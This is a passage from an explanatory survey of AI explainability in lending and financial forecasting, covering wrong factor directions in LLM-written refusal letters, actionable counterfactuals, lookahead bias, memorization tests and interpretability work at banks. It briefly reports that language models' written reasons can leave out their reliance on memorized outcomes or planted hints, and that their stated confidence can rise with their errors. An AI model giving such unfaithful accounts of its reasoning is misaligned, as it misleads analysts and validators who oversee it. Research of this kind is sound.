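Writing an accurate paragraph about a list of reasons is harder than reproducing the list. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that gave phi-2, a small older language model, the four strongest reasons for a credit decision and the direction of each. In the one case they audited, phi-2 reversed three of the directions, describing factors that lowered the risk as raising it. One case doesn't give an error rate, and current models are far more capable. But the instructions had already limited phi-2 to the strongest factors, so careful instructions alone did not prevent the error.

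*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) provides more systematic evidence, including refusals based on German Credit. Across its datasets, the two smallest language models correctly stated whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction only 71% to 76% of the time, and more expensive models did better. On German Credit, 43% of these errors involved three entries that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. A reader would probably find a letter with these errors more convincing than an accurate one.

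Software can catch many of these errors before the lender sends the letter. Pratama and Tseng check whether each factor in the text is on the list of measured reasons and whether its direction matches. A lender could also fill in a fixed template without a language model. Software checks compare the letter only with the attribution, so they can't detect a badly chosen comparison group or a wrong entry in the applicant's record.

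### When correcting the stated reason does not help

A counterfactual is useful to an applicant only if acting on it would change the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 and anyone who missed a payment in the past year. An applicant fails on both counts, but her refusal letter mentions only income. The reason is true, but if she gets a raise and reapplies within a year of the missed payment, the lender will refuse her again.

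Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, defines a test for this problem. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the smallest groups of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving out anything that defines what the person is asking for. Let $C$ be the facts in the explanation that the person could change without asking for something else. The explanation offers a way to approval only if

$$C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i$$

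The letter has to mention at least one changeable fact from every group. In the example, the groups are {income} and {missed payment}, so a letter that mentions only income doesn't meet this requirement.

Arunkumar applied the test to explanations by 20 language models, using rules for food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. One family was ineligible for public housing for two reasons: its assets were over the limit, and it owned a suitable home. Gemma 4 12B cited the correct regulation on assets but didn't mention the home, so the family could have followed the explanation, reduced its assets and still been refused.

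| Models | Share of explanations offering a way to approval, when several rules applied |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 medium-sized open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Checking whether the stated reasons were true identified the failed explanations no better than chance. But when Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna whether acting on the explanation would work, it separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. Instructing the models to list every rule behind the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 points for every open model that had scored below 90%.

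Even an explanation that passes may not tell the applicant what to do. When 13 of the models wrote explanations for the applicant, the changes they proposed led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases. In the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rested on something the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants. When nothing the applicant can do now would lead to approval, the lender should say so.

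These tests used exact rules, whereas many lenders add up points or use a statistical model. The same problem can still arise when a lender combines a score with fixed rules, such as refusing everyone with a recent bankruptcy. For a decision based on free text, nobody can list the groups of facts in advance, so the lender can't run Arunkumar's exact test.

### Legal duties and technical explanations

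An explanation can satisfy a legal department without helping the applicant. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about explainability under the AI Act. Several worried about superficial compliance. One, the head of an AI company, expected companies to adopt "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements", and considered tools like SHAP too technical for most users. The interviewees asked for clearer standards, rules tailored to each industry, explanations designed for their recipients, and methods that combine accurate models with simpler ones that explain them.

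The experts' worry is reasonable, but the interviews don't show how common superficial compliance is. The researchers contacted 50 people to find the eight, and none of the eight worked for a lender. The questions focused on what the Act requires of organisations that use AI systems, so the interviews provide little evidence about refused applicants. Most interviews also took place before or around the time of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which clarified the duty under the GDPR.

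Papers from 2026 suggest that the gap remains. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that research intended to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. It also describes the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski's argument that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany add that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. The SHAP values for the credit table had the same limit.

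Górski's phrase fits the list of highlighted words better than the scorecard. The Court of Justice wants explanations people can use to challenge a decision. An applicant who is told "you missed a payment in April" can produce a receipt, but no document can refute the weight a model gave to "between jobs".

### Letting the model extract facts and a scorecard decide

A lender can use a language model to read the text without letting it make the decision. In the baker's case, the model would fill in a short form.

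| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Months without work in the past year | 3 | Letter: "between jobs from March to May" |
| Months in current job | 2 | Letter: started in June |
| Average monthly income since June | €2,250 | Two salary payments |
| Returned payments in the past year | 0 | Bank transactions |

A scorecard would then calculate the applicant's score from these fields. The lender could show her the form before deciding, and she could correct it if, for example, the model had missed a second salary. If her score is too low, the software can try every permitted change to the fields and report one that would lead to approval, such as four more months in her job. This follows Arunkumar's advice to build explanations from the rules that make the decision. Synonyms can no longer affect the result directly, because the letter isn't an input to the scorecard.

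Wording can still affect the extraction. If the model records three months without work for "between jobs" but none for "my employment was interrupted", the scorecard will calculate correctly but give a factually wrong reason. The lender should rewrite letters in different styles, change names and other signs of protected traits, and check that the model fills in the form the same way each time. The applicant can at least see any remaining error on the form, unlike an error inside a model that reads the letter and makes the decision itself.

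The choice of fields on an application form can be unfair too. Counting months without work may disadvantage women who took time off to care for children, even if the form doesn't record sex. A lender can measure this effect and decide whether the field predicts repayment well enough to justify it. This is hard to do when a language model reads applicants' letters, because the effect may be spread across the wording of many letters.

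The main drawback may be lower accuracy, because a form leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to ask about, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Pratama and Tseng consider tree-based models better than simple weighted sums at credit scoring, though not overwhelmingly so. Rudin is more favourable to scorecards, arguing that readable models lose no accuracy. However, Pratama and Tseng's own more elaborate system caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a well-tuned standard model. In a comparison by AlMarri and colleagues, a conventional tree-based model also ranked borrowers better than any of the three language models, scoring 0.73 against 0.67 for the best of them, where 0.5 is chance. The language models had not been trained on loan data, so the comparison doesn't show how a specially trained one would perform.

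None of these credit experiments tested a system in which a language model extracts facts from the letter and a scorecard makes the decision. A fair test would give the same letters and bank statements to this system and to a language model that decides directly, then compare how well each predicts repayment, how often applicants find errors, and how many people who follow the advice are approved the next time. Until a lender can show that the direct model predicts repayment much better, the scorecard is the safer choice for refusals. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, applicants could still ask a person to review the decision, and the reviewer could check the form of extracted facts against the letter.

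## Financial forecasts from news and company filings

Investment analysts use language models to score news, read company filings and predict earnings or share prices, and they have to judge whether to believe the forecasts. Suppose a model reads a furniture maker's annual report and predicts that profit will rise by 8% because freight costs are falling. The analyst needs to see the passage and figure on freight costs, and know their date, because freight may have become more expensive since the report came out. They also need to know how uncertain the 8% forecast is, and whether lower freight costs have raised profits often enough to expect the same again. In a 2024 CFA Institute survey, investment professionals named lack of explainability as the second most common barrier to adopting AI, according to InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*.

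A regression on financial ratios meets most of these needs. In this invented example, it predicts a company's return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns:

$$\text{next year's return}=1+0.6\times\text{this year's return}-0.02\times\text{debt ratio}$$

A company with a return of 5% and a debt ratio of 50% gets a forecast of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3%, which shows that its debt lowered the forecast by one percentage point. Standard errors show how precisely the data determine each coefficient. The analyst can also re-estimate the formula using only data up to 2015 and check its forecasts for 2016. If the debt coefficient shrinks to zero in later years, debt has stopped being a useful predictor. Analysts can still fool themselves by trying many ratios and keeping the ones that happened to work, but they know which years of data went into the formula.

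### Scoring the tone of a sentence

FinBERT is a version of BERT trained further on financial text. It takes a sentence and outputs the probabilities that its tone is positive, negative or neutral. A common single score is the positive probability minus the negative one. Older methods mostly used fixed word lists, which can misclassify words like "liability" or "loss" when they are neutral in context. For example, a "limited liability company" is a legal form, and every insurer has a "loss ratio", the share of premiums it pays out in claims.

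The table shows invented probabilities for the sentence "The insurer will publish its loss ratio on Friday."

| Text | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Neutral (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 3 | 5 | 92 | −0.02 |
| Without "ratio" | 2 | 62 | 36 | −0.60 |
| Without "loss" | 2 | 2 | 96 | 0.00 |
| Without either word | 2 | 2 | 96 | 0.00 |

The model correctly classifies the sentence as neutral. But as with "no pneumonia", the Shapley values for the individual words are large and nearly cancel (−0.31 for "loss" and +0.29 for "ratio"). When "loss ratio" is treated as one unit, its value is −0.02.

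Even a correct tone score may not predict the share price. "Net loss narrowed to $4 million from $10 million" sounds positive, but the shares may fall if investors had expected a profit. Attribution over the sentence's words can't show this, because the sentence doesn't include investors' expectations.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Analysts usually test a trading strategy on past news, which they call backtesting. If a language model's training data include later events, the model's predictions may reflect them, an error called lookahead bias. Glasserman and Lin (2023) illustrate it in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* with the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The headline is neutral, but a model trained on later reports of poor earnings may classify it as bad news.

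Word scores don't show where a model's knowledge came from, and the model's written reasons can leave out that it relied on memory, just as they left out planted hints. Glasserman and Lin gave GPT-3.5 the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal". It called this bad news for Allergan's shares because of possible debt and integration problems. When they replaced "Allergan" with "Blahblahblah", it called the same headline good news. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later.

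Glasserman and Lin suspect that knowledge of the collapse influenced the first answer. One example can't prove this, and the model may have confused the two companies, since debt is usually a worry for the buyer. Either way, an analyst who read the explanation would have seen an ordinary argument about debt and no sign that the answer depended on Allergan's name.

### Hiding the company's name

To measure the effect on a larger scale, Glasserman and Lin used two collections of headlines, 129,431 from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters. GPT-3.5 judged whether each headline was good news, bad news or unclear for the company's shares. Glasserman and Lin simulated a strategy that bought the shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They then repeated the test with the names of the company and its main products hidden. The table shows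 average daily returns before trading costs, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| Headlines | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, same period | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

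GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so memory could help only in the first two rows. In those rows, hiding the company names raised returns, the opposite of what should have happened if memory had been the main influence. Glasserman and Lin conclude that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the content of the headline, and that this distraction lowered returns more than lookahead bias raised them. They expected the distraction to be stronger for large companies, which appear more often in training data, and the Thomson Reuters headlines are all about S&P 500 companies.

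The comparison measures only the net effect, so it doesn't show that lookahead bias was small. It is also only weak evidence that analysts should hide names when they score today's news, because the differences in the two collections after the cutoff have opposite signs and neither is clearly significant.

### Comparing dates before and after the training data end

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o's memory directly by asking it for past figures, such as the S&P 500's closing value on a given day. They also showed it front-page Wall Street Journal headlines and asked for the date. The version they used had training data up to October 2023.

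| Task | Before October 2023 | From October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Month and year of headlines | 90% right | 21% right |

The results after the cutoff cover only six quarters for GDP and 17 months for unemployment, but the S&P 500 figure covers 292 days and the difference is very large.

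A small error doesn't prove that the model has memorized the data. When the researchers gave the model the previous two days' closing values, its average error for the S&P 500 was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because the index rarely moves far in a day. The direction of the change is better evidence of memorization, because GPT-4o predicted it correctly on 81% of days before the cutoff but on only 54% after, which is close to chance.

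The model also had to state its confidence, from 0 to 100. If this number were reliable, errors would be much smaller when confidence was high, giving a strongly negative correlation between the two. For the S&P 500 without the previous closes, the correlation was −0.14 before the cutoff and −0.10 after. For inflation after the cutoff, it was +0.70, so the model tended to be more confident when its errors were larger, although this covers only 17 months. An analyst shouldn't treat a model's stated confidence as a measure of uncertainty without testing it.

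Telling a model to ignore information after a set date is a common precaution, but it failed when Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested it. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff. For the few quarters after that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

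Removing names did not reliably hide the company's identity either. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognised a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, including the quarter and year, from a text that mentioned production delays, a large order and a change in the tax laws. Such statements contain many more clues than a headline, so this doesn't show that Glasserman and Lin's method failed to the same extent. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) warns that masking can also damage the meaning of a text.

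Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no forecast of an event before the model's training cutoff can show how well the model would have done without knowing the outcome. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from poor skill or from imitating what forecasters believed at the time.

Adding a few months of newer data doesn't solve this. In 9 of 17 months after the cutoff, GPT-4o correctly identified whether the unemployment rate was above 4%. Even if we treat the months as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 28% to 77%, so the model could be useless or fairly good.

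The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may score an optimistic housing article from 2007 as negative, or pick out the risks that later materialised when it summarises an old earnings call. Extracting reported figures, names and dates is usually safe, because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened later. An analyst can therefore use a language model to fill a table from old filings, check the figures against the text, and forecast with a regression.

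### Models trained only on older text

Researchers have begun to train language models on text up to a fixed date, which restores the main advantage of re-estimating a regression. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents two models for every year from 1999 and finds that lookahead bias in its financial tests was "relatively modest". This doesn't contradict Lopez-Lira and colleagues, because a model may have memorized the unemployment rate, which thousands of articles repeat, but not how a small company's shares moved on a particular day.

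*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds a dated model that can follow instructions. The paper compares trading results by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. The dated model reached 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a model with later training data. From these results, the paper concludes that at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns from news remains without leaked information. The true share could be higher, because the dated model had less training data and may be worse at reading news.

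*DatedGPT* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by using twelve models of the same size, one for each training-data cutoff from 2013 to 2024. On 61,000 sets of headlines, each about one company on one day, the models whose training data ended before the outcomes achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Models whose training data covered the outcomes gained a statistically significant extra 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. So memory inflated the results, but the news also contained a real signal. A ratio of 3.20 would be exceptional for a real fund, and a backtest can't show whether the signal would persist once many investors traded on it.

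These models have only 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the models analysts use to write reports, and each new cutoff requires another round of training. For a larger model, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a diagnostic that estimates how likely each prompt is to have been in the training data, then tests whether forecasts are more accurate for prompts that were more likely to be in that data. If they are, memorization probably accounts for some of the accuracy.

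The cleanest test is to forecast figures that nobody has published yet, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does for economic indicators. But a year of monthly figures gives only twelve results, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

### Looking inside the model

Banks employ validators to check models independently of the people who build them. A validator of a sentiment model needs to know how it behaves on thousands of sentences, including ones nobody has tested. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who both work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, propose examining and changing the model's internal calculations. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed this kind of research for financial services. The details here come from Tatsat and Shater's 2025 preprint. Risk.net published an article by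 them under the same title in September 2026.

Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. If $x$ is the list of numbers at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=W_{\text{dec}}h$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

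ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The first part of the last formula keeps the rebuilt list $x'$ close to the original. The second part penalises active entries in $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally, each entry in $h$, called a feature, then stands for one recognisable idea.

Tatsat and Shater used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The method has three steps:

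1. **Find a feature.** Search for features that are active on financial text.
2. **Name it.** Another language model describes what the texts that activate it have in common, or Gemma itself describes it. Gemma's description of feature 471 was about credit and financial risk.
3. **Change it.** Raise or lower the feature while the model is working, and see how the output changes. This is called steering.

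They tested steering on sentences that people had sorted into five categories, from very negative to very positive, according to what the news meant for a company's finances and its ability to repay debt. After they raised feature 471, Gemma classified 953 "very positive" sentences correctly, up from 654. It misclassified 36 neutral sentences as "somewhat positive", down from 132.

This shows that the feature affects the output, which word highlights alone can't establish. But the preprint gives no overall accuracy and doesn't report steering an unrelated feature by the same amount, so the improvement may not depend on credit risk in particular. The feature's name could also be wrong, as with the learned concepts discussed earlier. A bank that steers a model to improve one task has in effect changed the model, so its validators would have to retest it on the other tasks.

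In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater trained a decision tree on the features to predict whether a headline would move a share price up or down. The tree's most important features include financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. The ticker symbols might worry a validator, because a tree could use them to learn which companies did well in the sample instead of how the content of headlines relates to price changes. The validator can spot this risk because the tree is readable, but only a test on later dates can show whether the problem is real.

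The preprint's other demonstrations are illustrations more than tests. One uses a few invented sentences to show how loan texts can be flagged when features linked to bias are unusually active. Flagging such language doesn't show that it changed a lending decision. Another looks up official documents when two financial features are weak, on the assumption that the model is then more likely to invent an answer. The only example of this lookup is a question about filing deadlines.

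Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that the methods are hard to apply to much larger models, and that locating an important part of a model doesn't always show how a factor such as volatility affected the decision. Banks that only buy access to a closed model can't use these methods, or any others that read a model's internal numbers.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply its *Guideline E-23* (2025) from 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI and models bought from other companies. Institutions should decide how explainable a model has to be when they plan it, based on its purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. Before the model goes into service, the institution reviews the requirements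 again and gives explanations to the people who need them. OSFI added guidance on explainability at several of these stages after institutions asked for more. The guideline doesn't prescribe a method such as SHAP, and it allows other controls when a model is a black box.

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that announced the change, excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative models still fall under the general expectations for risk management and governance. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

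Because of this exclusion, the guidance can cover one model but not another that does the same job. FinBERT only calculates probabilities for a sentence, so the guidance would probably cover it if a bank used it in forecasts. A chat model that scores the same sentence and writes a reason is generative, so the guidance doesn't cover it. Yet the chat model probably needs more checking, because its answers can vary and it may have memorized the outcome from its training data.

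*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, discusses what supervisors should do when a model can't meet the usual standard. Besides the familiar weaknesses of explanation methods, the paper points out that banks rarely know what text a language model was trained on. A bank may therefore not know which past events are covered in its forecasting model's training text.

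They suggest that supervisors could accept a complex model that is somewhat less explainable than they would like if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards, such as repeated tests of whether outputs stay consistent, human oversight, and automatic shutoffs for extreme conditions. They would either allow such models to calculate a bank's required capital only for certain risks or set a minimum for the result.

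This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on measuring performance fairly. A language model could beat a regression on forecasts for 2019 because its training data cover 2020. A validator should compare the two only on dates after the language model's training data end, and give both the same information. For the furniture maker, the bank could save each forecast before the results come out, along with the model version, the cited passage and a predicted range for profit. After enough companies have reported, the validator can count how often profits fell within the predicted range and check whether the language model did better than the regression.
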